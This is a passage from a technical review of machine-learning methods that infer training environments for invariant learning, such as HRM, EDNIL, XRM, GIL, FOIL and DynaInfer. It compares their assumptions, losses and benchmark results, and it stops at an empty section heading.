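HRM did better on house prices. Its worst error was 15% lower than ERM's, though its mean error was only 3% lower. Its worst error was also lower than that of IRM, for which Lin and colleagues had split the training data into five decades. ZIN had the lowest errors, but it also had a meaningful variable to group by.

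Giving HRM the same extra variable lowered its mean error from 0.462 to 0.422 but raised its worst error from 0.572 to 0.587. Lin and colleagues describe HRM's results as worse with the variable, although the mean error improved.

### Where HRM's assumption is reasonable

Like HRM, other methods for learning invariant predictors need assumptions. Liu and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the problem has no solution without prior knowledge or assumptions about its structure. EIIL needs a reference model that relies on spurious features, and the proposition supporting it in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) assumes that the model uses only those features. ZIN needs a suitable Z, and choosing one requires some knowledge of what causes what. Even when IRM is given environment labels, the environments must differ in the right way.

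The remaining criticism is that HRM's assumption is hard to see, and Lin and colleagues asked for such assumptions to be made explicit. Liu and colleagues' Assumption 4.1 comes close to doing this, but it compares the true sources and does not guarantee that the clustering will find them.

The assumption is most plausible when the sources differ sharply in how Ψ relates to Y and Y varies little otherwise. Suppose one source follows the line y = ψ and another follows y = −ψ. If the scatter around each line has a standard deviation of 0.3, a point at ψ = 1 has only about a 0.04% chance of lying closer to the wrong line. The groups then mostly reflect the sources, and selection on the outcome hardly matters. With a standard deviation of 1, the chance is 16%. Because HRM removes Φ from the clustering, whatever Φ contributes to Y becomes part of this scatter, so a strong invariant feature makes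 the sources harder to separate.

Another reason HRM's selection-bias simulation is a favorable case is that P(Y|X) was the same in both training sources, so the pooled data determined the invariant features. HRM's success there is therefore consistent with the impossibility result. HRM might also suit a merged dataset in which one hospital's scanner marks sick patients and another's marks healthy ones. HRM would be a poor choice if a spurious feature were only slightly more reliable in one source than in another, as in Colored MNIST's official environments.

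### Refinements since 2023

Later work has mostly replaced one assumption with another. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) proposed TIVA in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*. The method searches X for features that are independent of Y and groups the data by them. It needs no separate Z, and its groups are designed not to select on the outcome.

The proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that independence in the data reflects the causal structure. Under this assumption, a feature that is independent of Y cannot be an effect of Y, and it gives no further information about Y once Φ is known. The method also requires that such features exist and that the variant features change with them. In the table of shapes and colors, both features depend on the label, so TIVA would have no feature to group the data by.

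Faithfulness can also fail. In the earlier example of a reviewer who ticks correct labels, a tick alone gives no information about whether the label is "cat" or "dog", so TIVA could choose the ticks for grouping. But the reviewer bases each tick on the label, and anyone who also knows the animal can use the tick to predict the label. Grouping by ticks would therefore select on the outcome.

On the house prices, TIVA had a mean error of 0.305 and a worst error of 0.427, both lower than ZIN's. Tan and colleagues report exactly the same figures for HRM as the ZIN paper, so their tables are not a second test of HRM. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) showed that ZIN and TIVA fit the same formulation, in which the method learns how much weight to give each environment.

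In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) proved a similar impossibility result for graphs, such as molecules. They then added an assumption called variation consistency, which requires the invariant and variant parts to differ in how strongly they are related to the label in every training environment. They state that this assumption resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample.

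As printed, the assumption does not settle which features are invariant. Both explanations satisfy it, since shape's 75% differs from color's 80% and 90% when shape is invariant, and color's 85% differs from shape's 80% and 70% when color is invariant. Choosing between the two explanations still requires knowing whether the invariant or the variant feature is more strongly related to the label.

Two papers from 2026 examine how much environment labels help. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* shows that labeled environments can determine which features are invariant in cases where uniform data cannot. One condition is that variant features do not exactly compensate for a missing invariant one. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* gives a sufficient condition for data with d dimensions, k of them invariant. Meeting it takes at least d − k + 1 environments, which is six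 for ten dimensions with five invariant ones. Two environments can meet it only when there is a single variant dimension. Fewer environments than the condition requires can be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

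## The multi-head network version of 2022

KerHRM can handle images, but the computation it needs rises steeply with the number of images and the size of the network. In *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (NeurIPS 2022), Huang, Liao and colleagues rebuilt the loop from ordinary neural networks. Their method, EDNIL, still alternates between clustering and prediction steps, and it can start from large pretrained networks. In their experiments, EDNIL was more accurate than KerHRM and its results varied much less between runs.

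### Separate networks for the two steps

The clustering step needs the variant features that a successful prediction step discards. KerHRM gets them from an untrained network, while EDNIL trains a separate network for each step. The inference network sorts the data into environments, and the prediction network learns to predict Y in a way that works in all of them. The prediction network can discard the variant features Ψ without harm, because the inference network represents them with its own encoder. After training, users need only the prediction network.

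The inference network's encoder turns each input into features that should capture Ψ. Output layers called heads, one per environment, then predict Y from these features. Each head corresponds to one cluster regression in HRM. Because the heads share the encoder, adding an environment requires only one more head. Huang and colleagues tried between two and five heads. On Colored MNIST, where two were enough, the extra heads became redundant and did little harm. Before the loop starts, EDNIL trains the encoder and one head on the pooled data in the ordinary way.

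The design assumes that Φ causes Y, that Y causes Ψ, and that the environment directly affects only Ψ. A data point's environment then gives no information about Y, either by itself or once Φ is known, but it changes how Ψ relates to Y. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not satisfy these assumptions.

### Assigning points to heads

Write ℓₑ for the loss of head e on a data point. The probability that the point belongs to environment e is

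P(e | x, y) = exp(−ℓₑ/τ) / Σₖ exp(−ℓₖ/τ),

where the sum runs over all the heads. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how sharply the assignment favors the head with the smallest loss.

Take an image from Colored MNIST that is green but has label 1, while most images with that label are red. Suppose head A has learned to follow color and gives label 1 a probability of 0.1. Head B has learned the opposite rule and gives it 0.7. Their losses are −ln 0.1 = 2.303 and −ln 0.7 = 0.357. With τ = 0.5, the two terms are

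- head A: exp(−2.303/0.5) = 0.01
- head B: exp(−0.357/0.5) = 0.49

The image therefore belongs to head B's environment with probability 0.49/0.50 = 0.98. With τ = 1 this would be 0.875.

For squared error, EDNIL's formula is the same as HRM's with τ = 2σ² and equal cluster weights. The equal weights matter for small environments. In the earlier HRM example with σ = 1, the point that fitted the minority line better still had a 79% chance of joining the majority cluster. Under EDNIL's formula, this chance falls to 17%.

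### Three losses for the inference network

The diversification loss pushes the heads apart:

−Σᵢ wᵢ · log( maxₑ P(e | xᵢ, yᵢ) ).

Without this loss, the heads could all learn the same rule. Two identical heads give every point a probability of 0.5 for each environment, so each point contributes ln 2, or 0.69, before weighting, which is the highest possible value with two heads. The green image above would contribute only 0.02. Minimizing the loss improves the predictions of a point's most probable head and worsens those of the others, whereas HRM only fits each regression to its own points. The weights wᵢ give more importance to points in small environments, up to a cap that keeps training stable.

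On Colored MNIST, at least three different splits bring the diversification loss close to zero:

- **By label:** one head always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1.
- **By shape:** one head follows the digit's shape and the other predicts the opposite.
- **By color:** one head follows the color and the other predicts the opposite.

In each case, every image fits one head perfectly and contradicts the other. Only the split by color helps the prediction step, and the remaining two losses are meant to rule out the other splits.

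The label independence loss works against the split by label:

averageₑ [ Σ_y P(y | e) · log P(y | e) ].

This value is lowest when the labels within each environment are as mixed as possible. Environments that each contain a single label give 0, the maximum, while environments with equal shares of two labels give −0.69. The split by color comes close to −0.69 because color agrees with the label equally often for both labels. When Y is continuous, Huang and colleagues first divide it into quartiles. The loss then also discourages splits into high and low values of Y, since such splits can mislead HRM.

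The invariance preservation loss carries feedback from the prediction network:

Varₑ( average loss of the prediction network in environment e ).

EDNIL freezes the prediction network and adjusts the environments so that the network does about equally well in each. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and the network always predicts according to shape. Under the split by shape, its predictions match every label in one environment and none in the other, so the variance is large. Under the split by color, they match 80% of the labels in both environments, so the variance is zero.

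This feedback helps only if the prediction network has already learned mostly invariant features. If the network still relies on color, the same loss penalizes the split by color and allows the split by shape. An early mistake could then sustain itself, as it can in HRM.

The inference network minimizes the sum of the three losses, with adjustable weights on the last two.

### Training on uncertain environments

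In the prediction step, EDNIL puts each point in its most probable environment and trains the prediction network with the IRM penalty rather than the gradient-variance penalty of HRM and KerHRM. Early environments may be poor, so EDNIL weights environments by confidence. The confidence cₑ is the average probability P(e | x, y) among the points in environment e, and its weight is cₑ divided by the sum of all the confidences. If two environments have confidences of 0.98 and 0.70, their weights are 0.58 and 0.42. The weight multiplies both the environment's loss and its penalty. EDNIL applies the full IRM penalty only after the first 20% to 80% of training, so that the network can learn basic features first.

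### Results on four datasets

Huang and colleagues tested EDNIL on four classification problems with strong spurious correlations:

- **Adult:** The task is to predict high income. In the resampled training data, 90% of men and 10% of women have high incomes. The hardest test set reverses these rates.
- **Colored MNIST:** The set-up is the same as in the KerHRM paper, with 20% label noise. Color agrees with the label in only 10% of the hardest test images.
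- **Waterbirds:** The hardest group is water birds on land backgrounds. All methods start from ResNet-34, a pretrained image network.
- **SNLI:** The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The second sentence alone often gives away the answer. The hardest group is the 16% of pairs for which a model that reads only that sentence is confidently wrong. All methods start from DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model.

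The table gives accuracy, in percent, on the hardest test set or group. The ± figures are standard deviations between runs.

| Method | Adult | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 40.7 ± 0.5 | 21.7 ± 0.8 | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 52.6 ± 0.9 |
| EIIL | 70.2 ± 1.7 | 63.1 ± 0.5 | 68.6 ± 5.4 | 51.7 ± 1.3 |
| KerHRM, all ten runs | 67.9 ± 9.3 | 58.0 ± 11.5 | not run | not run |
| KerHRM, best five runs | 75.6 ± 1.9 | 66.1 ± 0.7 | not run | not run |
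| EDNIL | 77.5 ± 0.3 | 75.2 ± 0.4 | 78.6 ± 4.3 | 54.5 ± 1.0 |
| IRM with oracle environments | 78.8 ± 0.4 | 75.2 ± 0.3 | 83.2 ± 2.2 | 56.9 ± 1.1 |

On all four datasets, EDNIL was the best of the methods that don't use environment labels. It closed almost all of the gap between ERM and IRM with oracle environments on Adult and Colored MNIST, but only 56% of it on Waterbirds and 44% on SNLI. The first two datasets have artificial correlations with one or two simple attributes, which makes the environments easier to find. On SNLI, where the bias arose naturally as people wrote the sentences, EDNIL beat ERM by less than two percentage points.

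EDNIL's robustness also lowers its accuracy on test data that resemble the training data. On Adult, it reached 80.7% on such data, compared with 92.4% for ERM. IRM with oracle environments reached only 79.9%, so this drop is normal when a method gives up a feature that is still predictive.

On Adult, removing the label independence loss reduced EDNIL's accuracy to 41.3%, about the same as ERM's. Huang and colleagues report that the labels alone then determined the environments. Removing the feedback from the prediction network instead reduced accuracy to 72.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.3. The feedback therefore added five points and made the results more consistent, but most of EDNIL's gain over ERM did not depend on it.

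EDNIL also did best on a regression problem from the KerHRM paper, with selection bias and rotated columns. Its mean error across six test environments was 2.22, compared with 3.53 for KerHRM, 3.62 for EIIL and 5.37 for ERM. The KerHRM result roughly replicated the 3.47 that Liu and colleagues had reported for the same setting.

### Whether EDNIL can tell shape from color

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues varied how often color disagreed with the label in training, from 10% to 30% of images, and kept the label noise at 20%, so color was more reliable than shape in some training sets and less reliable in others. EDNIL's performance stayed close to that of IRM with oracle environments throughout. EIIL failed when shape was more reliable, as it had in Creager and colleagues' own test.

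EDNIL therefore doesn't simply treat the more predictive feature as variant. This may be because networks learn color more easily than shape, whichever is more reliable, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

Lin and colleagues' impossibility result still applies. If the same pooled data came from sources in which color is the invariant feature, EDNIL would still rely on shape and be wrong. Huang and colleagues did not test EDNIL on such a dataset, so its success on Colored MNIST shows that its inductive biases suit this problem, not that it can identify invariant features in general.

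### Why IRM scores so much higher than in the KerHRM paper

IRM reached 75.2% on Colored MNIST here but only 46.8% in the KerHRM paper, although both versions have 20% label noise. One reason is that the two papers grouped the images differently. Liu and colleagues gave IRM the two true sources, in which color agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time. Huang and colleagues put every image whose color agrees with its label in one group and the rest in another, so the rates are 100% and 0%.

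This makes the IRM penalty much more effective. Consider a model that uses only color and always has 85% confidence. Its log-odds are ±1.73, and the derivative in the IRM penalty equals 1.73 times the difference between its confidence and its actual accuracy in the environment. Adding up the squares gives

- true sources: 1.73² × (0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.015
- oracle groups: 1.73² × (0.15² + 0.85²) = 2.24

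The penalty is about 150 times as large with the oracle groups. A model that uses only shape and predicts with 80% confidence has no penalty under either grouping.

The small training set in the KerHRM paper probably made the problem worse, because a weak penalty is harder to estimate from few images. IRM reached 66.9% in Arjovsky and colleagues' original experiment, which had similar sources and far more images, despite higher label noise. But Liu and colleagues point out that they chose their settings without test data, while the original experiment used test data to choose them.

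*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* compares groupings on Colored MNIST. IRM's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 72.2% when the shares of images whose color disagreed with the label in the two training environments changed from 10% and 20% to 20% and 80%. This supports the argument that more contrast helps, but if the two environments were equally large, the change also removed the overall correlation between color and label. In Huang and colleagues' version, color still predicts the label in the pooled data, and only the grouping shows that this correlation is spurious.

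Oracle IRM is therefore an upper bound on IRM's performance, because the experimenter already knows the spurious feature and sorts every training example by it. Ordinary source labels, such as hospital names, would rarely divide the data so sharply.

### KerHRM's variation between runs and its cost

Liu and colleagues ran each method five times on Colored MNIST and left out the variances because they were "relatively small". Huang and colleagues found that KerHRM's results depended heavily on the random seed, which sets the network's starting values, among other things. On Colored MNIST, the best five of ten runs averaged 66.1%, close to the original 64.8%, but all ten averaged 58.0%, so the other five averaged only 49.9%. On Adult, the best five averaged 75.6% and the other five 60.2%.

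A user can't identify the best runs without test data in which the correlation has changed, so the average over all ten runs is the fairer measure of what to expect from KerHRM.

KerHRM was at a disadvantage on Colored MNIST because Huang and colleagues trained it on 5,000 randomly chosen images, a tenth of what the other methods received. They followed the original recommendation in doing this, since KerHRM requires a lot of computation. They left it out of the Waterbirds and SNLI tests. More data might have made KerHRM more accurate and its results more consistent, but its results also varied widely on Adult, where they mention no such reduction.

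EDNIL took about two minutes per run on Colored MNIST, 40 minutes on Waterbirds and an hour on SNLI, all on a single consumer graphics card. Huang and colleagues give no running times for KerHRM.

### Choosing settings without shifted validation data

As with HRM, tuning these methods on validation data from the training mixture can select the wrong model. On Colored MNIST with 20% label noise, a model that relies on color scores 85% on such data, while one that relies on shape scores at most 80%.

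Checking each true source separately doesn't solve the problem. For IRM, Liu and colleagues chose the settings with the highest accuracy in the worse of the two training sources. A model that follows color scores 90% and 80% in those sources, and a model that reads shapes perfectly scores 80% in both. Their worst scores are equal, so a shape model that misreads a few digits scores lower than the color model. This may be another reason for IRM's low accuracy in the KerHRM paper.

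Huang and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data, used the inference network to sort these points into environments, and chose the settings whose lowest score across environments was highest. This requires no environment labels or shifted data. The standard Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, so they first mixed it into the training data to remove this advantage. If the inference network splits Colored MNIST by color, a model that follows color gets 0% in one environment, while one that follows shape gets about 80% in both, so the rule correctly chooses the model that follows shape.

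However, the rule depends on good environments, and some of the settings it is used to choose, such as the temperature and the loss weights, determine those environments. If a setting produced random groups, a model that follows color would score 85% in each of them, better than any model that follows shape could do. Huang and colleagues don't discuss this risk, but their results suggest that it did not cause serious trouble on these four datasets.

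The same difficulty affects EIIL's reference model. On Waterbirds, training it for 500 steps gave a higher validation score than training it for 100 steps (95.8% compared with 94.7%), but a worse test result. EDNIL also starts from ordinary training, yet its results changed little with the number of steps.

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, made a broader version of this criticism. They argue that methods which infer environments from a model's errors need human-labeled validation data to decide when to stop training that model, which defeats the methods' purpose. They report that on Waterbirds, such methods reach 79% accuracy in the worst group if training stops at the right moment and 68% if it doesn't. EIIL's two results fit this pattern, with 78.7% in Creager and colleagues' own test and 68.6% in Huang and colleagues'.

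An alternative, XRM, trains two networks on separate random halves of the data. When one network makes a confident mistake on an example outside its half, XRM tends to give the other network the mistaken label for that example. Both networks then rely more and more on the shortcut. After training, XRM puts every example that at least one network misclassifies into one environment and the rest into another. It chooses the settings that changed the most labels, on the assumption that confident mistakes come from the shortcut.

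### How the scores rank now

Later papers rarely test EDNIL or KerHRM, so they can only be ranked against current methods through indirect comparisons. Huang and colleagues did test KerHRM as outsiders, but they had designed a competing method.

Waterbirds offers the most comparisons, and EDNIL's 78.6% is now well behind later results. Pezeshki and colleagues reached 88.1% in the worst group by running group DRO on XRM's environments, slightly more than the 86.5% they got with human labels. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* lists 87.8% for its own version of group DRO and 91.2% for a method that retrains a network's last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group.

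These figures aren't directly comparable with EDNIL's. The two in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* come from ResNet-50, a larger network than ResNet-34. Access to group labels also differs. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* notes that several leading methods rely on them, and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that in its own comparisons, "all methods ultimately rely on group information for final model selection". XRM is the closest match to EDNIL because it needs no human environment labels. It improved on its ERM baseline by 21.7 points, compared with 5.8 for EDNIL, but the standard validation set with balanced backgrounds would give XRM an advantage that Huang and colleagues deliberately gave up.

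XRM's results also support the choice of oracle groups for Colored MNIST. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was only 10.1% with the human environment labels, but 69.7% with XRM's environments, which separated the images in minority colors from the rest.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that environments from a separate model may not match the features that the final model learns. Their method, *ProME*, therefore takes its environments from the same network that makes the predictions. It first trains the network in the ordinary way, then measures how much closer each example lies to the average of its own class than to that of the other class, and splits the data at the median. Average worst-group accuracy across their benchmarks was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. Unlike EDNIL, ProME needs validation data with group labels,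 which it uses to refit the last layer and choose the final model.

Later results on Adult mainly show that inferring environments can hurt accuracy. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (2026) used a different version of the dataset, on which worst-case accuracy was 78.5% for ERM and only 78.8% for IRM with environment labels. EIIL, which infers environments, reached 69.9%, almost nine points below ERM.

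## Uses on graphs, recommendations, time series and physical systems, 2022 to 2026

From 2022 on, researchers adapted the loop to data where the variant features Ψ are neither a set of columns nor a direction in feature space. GIL classifies graphs such as molecules, InvPref recommends items to users, FOIL forecasts time series, and DynaInfer models physical and biological systems whose equations differ between environments. All four revise their environments during training, but they define Ψ differently, and DynaInfer keeps Ψ instead of discarding it.

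| Method | What plays the part of Ψ | How data get their environments | What training aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIL | The edges outside a chosen subgraph | k-means on an encoding of those edges | Similar gradients in every environment |
| InvPref | The part of a user's behavior that depends on circumstances | Expectation-maximization | A representation that doesn't reveal the environment |
| FOIL | Any variant information the forecasting model still uses | Best-fitting head, then a vote among neighboring times | Similar losses in every environment |
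| DynaInfer | The part of the equations specific to one environment | Best-fitting network | A shared model with a small correction for each environment |

### Graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, like the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In *Learning Invariant Graph Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that some of the edges in each graph form an invariant subgraph, Φ, whose relationship to the label is the same in every environment. The remaining edges are Ψ. In a molecule, Φ might be the chemical group that makes it active, and Ψ the scaffold that holds the group.

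GIL uses a graph neural network to compute a vector for each node from the node and its neighbors. It scores each edge by the dot product of the vectors at its two ends and keeps a fixed percentage of the edges, those with the highest scores, as the subgraph Φ. A second network turns the remaining edges into one vector per graph, and k-means sorts these vectors into two to four environments. A third network predicts the label from Φ. Its training objective is the average loss plus HRM's penalty on gradient variance. The parts train together, so the subgraphs and environments are updated throughout training rather than in long separate rounds.

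The main test, SP-Motif, uses artificial graphs that attach one of three motifs (a cycle, a house or a crane) to one of three bases (a tree, a ladder or a wheel). The label is the motif, but each motif appears with a matching base in a share r of the training graphs. In one test set, every combination is equally common, so the base doesn't help predict the label. As r rose from 1/3, where there is no spurious correlation, to 0.8, accuracy on this set fell from 53.6% to 37.8% for ERM, from 53.7% to 45.8% for GSAT, which selects subgraphs without inferring environments, and from 55.4% to 51.2% for GIL. At r = 0.9, GIL led GSAT by only 1.8 points (46.0% against 44.2%), well within the variation between runs.

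GIL also had the best scores on four real datasets. On MOLHIV, where the test molecules have different scaffolds from the training molecules, GIL scored 79.1 and ERM scored 76.2, on a scale where random guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. With two stronger base networks, however, GIL added only 0.2 points.

Unlike HRM, GIL clusters on Ψ without using Y. This avoids sorting the data by outcome, but it weakens the invariance test. A graph's environment depends only on the graph, so the whole graph, including Ψ, counts as invariant, as does any set of features that identifies the environment. The gradient penalty has the same weakness. With unlimited data, a flexible model that predicts the correct probabilities from the whole graph has an average gradient of zero in every environment, so the penalty is also zero.

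GIL can still exclude Ψ for other reasons. It has to drop a fixed share of the edges, and on SP-Motif the motif's edges are the best ones to keep. The penalty may also work against a model that uses a few edges of the base, if they are too few to identify the environment. Li and colleagues found that varying the penalty's weight from one millionth to one changed accuracy only slightly, while the share of edges to keep mattered more. This suggests that much of GIL's advantage comes from selecting a subgraph of the right size.

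The theorem doesn't settle the matter, because it requires the invariant and variant subgraphs to be independent. In the SP-Motif training sets, the two subgraphs are correlated whenever r is above 1/3, which makes the problem hard.

The impossibility result that Chen, Bian and colleagues proved for graphs also applies here. Their method, GALA, adds an assistant model that has to be sensitive to changes of environment. GALA uses the assistant's correct and incorrect predictions to tell different variant subgraphs apart, so it uses the label. The user therefore has to supply an assistant whose errors help separate these subgraphs, much as EIIL needs a suitably biased reference model.

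### Recommendations

Recommendation systems learn from records of what users clicked, bought or rated. The 2024 paper *Invariant debiasing learning for recommendation via biased imputation* describes the usual assumption that this behavior combines an invariant preference, the user's true taste, with a variant preference that depends on unobserved circumstances. For example, someone may click on a film because they like the genre or because the site put it at the top of the page.

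*User Invariant Preference Learning for Multi-Behavior Recommendation* (2025) describes InvPref, a 2022 method, as using expectation-maximization to divide the records into "virtual environments" and update them. InvPref learns the invariant preference by adversarial training, which typically means making the environment impossible to guess from the representation, as in Matsuura and Harada's 2019 method. It also has the same drawback. If one environment contains more horror fans, a taste for horror helps reveal the environment, so the training discourages the model from using it, even if it predicts clicks equally well in every environment.

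Like HRM, InvRL (*Invariant Representation Learning for Multimedia*, 2022) alternates between clustering user-item interactions and using IRM to learn a representation that predicts them consistently across the clusters. It then trains a final recommender on that representation.

Discarding the variant features Ψ is a particular problem in recommendation, because a recommendation should suit one person in one situation. If someone watches short videos on weekdays and long films on weekends, their preference changes with the environment, but knowing it still helps in choosing what to recommend on a Monday. *Invariant debiasing learning for recommendation via biased imputation* criticizes earlier invariant methods for losing such information. Its method learns invariant and variant preferences separately, then combines them in the final model.

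The identification problem also remains in recommendation. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, argue that existing methods can infer hidden states from user logs, but that the data don't determine what these states mean or how they affect preferences. To address this, they add structure to the model by making the distribution of the hidden environment depend on the user.

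### Forecasts with missing causes

A forecasting model predicts the next window of values from a past window. Its data will often shift because it trains on the past and is used on the future. Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues (2024), none of whom had worked on HRM, introduced FOIL for this problem in *Time-Series Forecasting for Out-of-Distribution Generalization Using Invariant Learning*.

They argue that time series violate the assumption that Y = f(Φ) + ε with a constant P(Y|Φ), because the inputs always leave out some direct causes of the target (U), such as a new epidemic or a change of policy. Φ is then not sufficient to predict Y up to random noise, and it isn't invariant if U is more common in some environments. For example, if a clinic at a given temperature sees 10 flu patients in a normal week and 50 during an outbreak, and outbreaks affect 30% of winter weeks and 5% of summer weeks,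 the expected number at that temperature is 22 in winter and 12 in summer.

FOIL therefore aims at the part of the target that the inputs can predict, Y_suf. It assumes that U acts on a whole forecast window in the same way:

Y = α(U) · Y_suf + β(U).

Under this assumption, U can only shift or stretch the window's values. FOIL rescales the actual and predicted windows to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before computing the squared error. If the actual values are 10, 20, 30 and 20, a forecast of 1, 2, 3 and 2 has an error of zero. The loss equals 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two windows, so it measures how closely their ups and downs match, regardless of level.

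Users also need forecasts at the right level, so FOIL adds the ordinary loss with an adjustable weight, which restores some of U's influence. The assumption about U is restrictive, since an epidemic that starts halfway through a window changes the shape of the series within that window. Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues suggest dividing the window into segments in such cases.

FOIL starts from random environments and then repeats these steps:

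1. It trains the forecasting model on the current environments. The objective combines the average rescaled loss, the ordinary loss and the variance of the rescaled loss between environments.
2. It freezes the model's internal representation and fits one output head per environment, as in EDNIL. Each window moves to the head with the lowest rescaled loss.
3. It replaces each window's environment with the most common one among its neighbors in time.

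The variance penalty in the first step is lowest when the losses are equal, but even a correct model may have unequal losses. In the regression example at the start of this report, the correct predictor has a squared error of 10 in one dataset and 20 in the other, so this kind of penalty would count against it.

Unlike HRM, which clusters on the features its predictor has discarded, FOIL clusters on those its predictor still uses. If the representation contains variant features, the heads can use them in different ways, and the next round of training penalizes the model for relying on them. Once only invariant features remain, in theory no useful environments are left, but in practice the heads can still sort the windows by the noise in the target, as HRM does in the single-source example in the section on the impossibility proof.

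The vote among neighbors is meant to prevent this. In an ablation, removing the vote hurt FOIL's performance more than removing environment inference altogether, on all four test datasets. Even with the vote, a long run of unusual values can still form its own environment, because neighboring windows overlap. Two 24-hour windows that start an hour apart share 23 of their 24 values.

The datasets cover exchange rates, flu-like illness and the temperatures of electricity transformers at two sites. Splitting the flu data into two environments produced one made up mainly of winter weeks and another mainly of summer weeks, with the 2009 swine flu period belonging more to the winter environment. These groups make sense, although a vote among neighbors favors long blocks such as seasons anyway.

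FOIL reduced the mean squared error of Informer, an older forecasting model, by 76% to 85% on average. Most of this gain has little to do with environments. FOIL includes RevIN, an existing technique that rescales each input window and reverses the scaling in the forecast, and RevIN alone achieves most of the reduction:

| Dataset | Informer | Informer with RevIN | Informer with FOIL |
|---|---|---|---|
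| Exchange rates | 0.782 | 0.169 | 0.136 |
| Flu-like illness | 3.974 | 1.350 | 1.047 |
| Transformer temperature, site 1 | 0.965 | 0.108 | 0.088 |
| Transformer temperature, site 2 | 3.070 | 0.236 | 0.210 |

RevIN accounts for 90% to 99% of the improvement in each row. FOIL's error is still 9% to 13% lower than the best alternative's on every dataset. However, the paper's main results list FOIL's errors for the same forecast length as 0.142 on exchange rates and 0.222 at the second site, which would cut its lead on those two datasets to 5% or 6%.

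PatchTST is a fairer test of what the rest of FOIL adds, because it is a stronger forecasting model and already uses RevIN. FOIL cut its average error by 10–31%. Environment inference accounts for only part of this gain, since removing the rescaled loss hurt FOIL more than removing environment inference did.

Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues did not compare FOIL with HRM, KerHRM or EDNIL. They describe HRM and KerHRM as methods for data with few raw features and EDNIL as a method for classification, although Huang and colleagues had also tested EDNIL on a regression problem.

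### Trajectories of physical systems

DynaInfer, the method in *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System*, learns equations of motion from recorded trajectories. HRM coauthor Peng Cui is also a coauthor of this paper. One of its test systems describes the numbers of prey (m) and predators (n):

dm/dt = αm − βmn, dn/dt = δmn − γn.

Here β is the rate at which predators eat prey, and δ is how much the predators' numbers grow as a result. The nine environments combine three values of β with three values of δ. A single model trained on all the trajectories would learn an average that is wrong for every environment.

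Earlier methods use environment labels to learn one component that all environments share and a correction for each environment. A penalty keeps the corrections small, because otherwise they could fit the data without the shared component learning anything. The corrections correspond to Ψ, but the model needs them to make its predictions. DynaInfer therefore uses HRM's alternation to predict well in each known environment and adapt quickly to new ones, rather than to find an invariant predictor.

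DynaInfer infers the missing environment labels. It starts with randomly initialized networks, one per assumed environment, and assigns each trajectory to the network that predicts it best. It then retrains the shared component and the corrections on these groups, and repeats. The procedure resembles k-means, with a network in place of each cluster's center. Assignment and retraining both lower the same loss, unlike the steps in HRM. For a new trajectory, DynaInfer chooses the environment using the prediction error on a short initial segment.

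The table gives the mean squared error on test trajectories, in units of 0.00001, for three simulated systems. All rows use the same base model, LEADS.

| Source of the environments | Predators and prey | Chemical reaction | Fluid flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trajectories in one | 7,410 | 960 | 6,710 |
| Random | 7,380 | 936 | 6,580 |
| A separate one for each trajectory | 49 | 165 | 4,110 |
| DynaInfer | 7.9 | 4.1 | 705 |
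| True labels | 7.0 | 13.4 | 655 |

DynaInfer comes close to the results of training with the true labels on two systems and does better on the chemical reaction. Its assignments converged to the true ones, so better labels can't explain that advantage. The path that training took may explain it. With two other base models, the true labels did slightly better on the chemical reaction. On the predator-prey system, those two models had about six times the error with DynaInfer's labels as with the true ones. The variation between runs was larger than the average error, so a few runs probably ended with poor assignments.

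DynaInfer doesn't require the user to know the number of environments, but guessing too low greatly increases the error. With nine true environments, assuming eight made the error 15 times as large as assuming nine. Guesses from 10 to 36 mostly gave errors one to five times as large as the correct guess did. DynaInfer left most of the extra networks unused and settled on 8 to 11 groups. KerHRM and EDNIL also tolerated extra environments, so for all three methods a high guess seems safer than a low one.

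These simulations are an easy case for assigning environments. In the predator and prey data, the wrong networks' errors were more than 1,000 times the right network's on every training trajectory. Measurement noise would narrow that gap.

DynaInfer also uses information about which measurements belong to the same trajectory, which would still help with noisy data. In the earlier example with the lines y = ψ and y = −ψ and a scatter of 1, a single point at ψ = 1 had a 16% chance of lying closer to the wrong line. If ten such points are known to share a source, the chance of assigning the group to the wrong line falls to about 0.08%. FOIL's vote similarly assumes that neighboring times share an environment. HRM treats every point separately, so it can't average out noise in this way.

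### Related methods that don't sort data points

*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* also alternates between updating environments and updating a model, but it creates environments by transforming the data instead of dividing it. The user specifies a family of transformations, such as rotating an image, and the method learns how often to apply each one. Every training example can therefore appear in every environment. Unlike HRM, the method requires the user to know what kind of change to expect. On rotated digits, it reached 94.2% accuracy at the worst angle, compared with 65.8% for IRM. But IRM trained on only two angles, while the distribution this method learned covered all angles about evenly.

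In *Clustered Invariant Risk Minimization*, Murata, Nitanda and Suzuki (2025) start with labeled environments and cluster the environments instead of the data points. They learn one invariant representation for all the environments and a separate predictor for each cluster.

### Repeated inference compared with a single split

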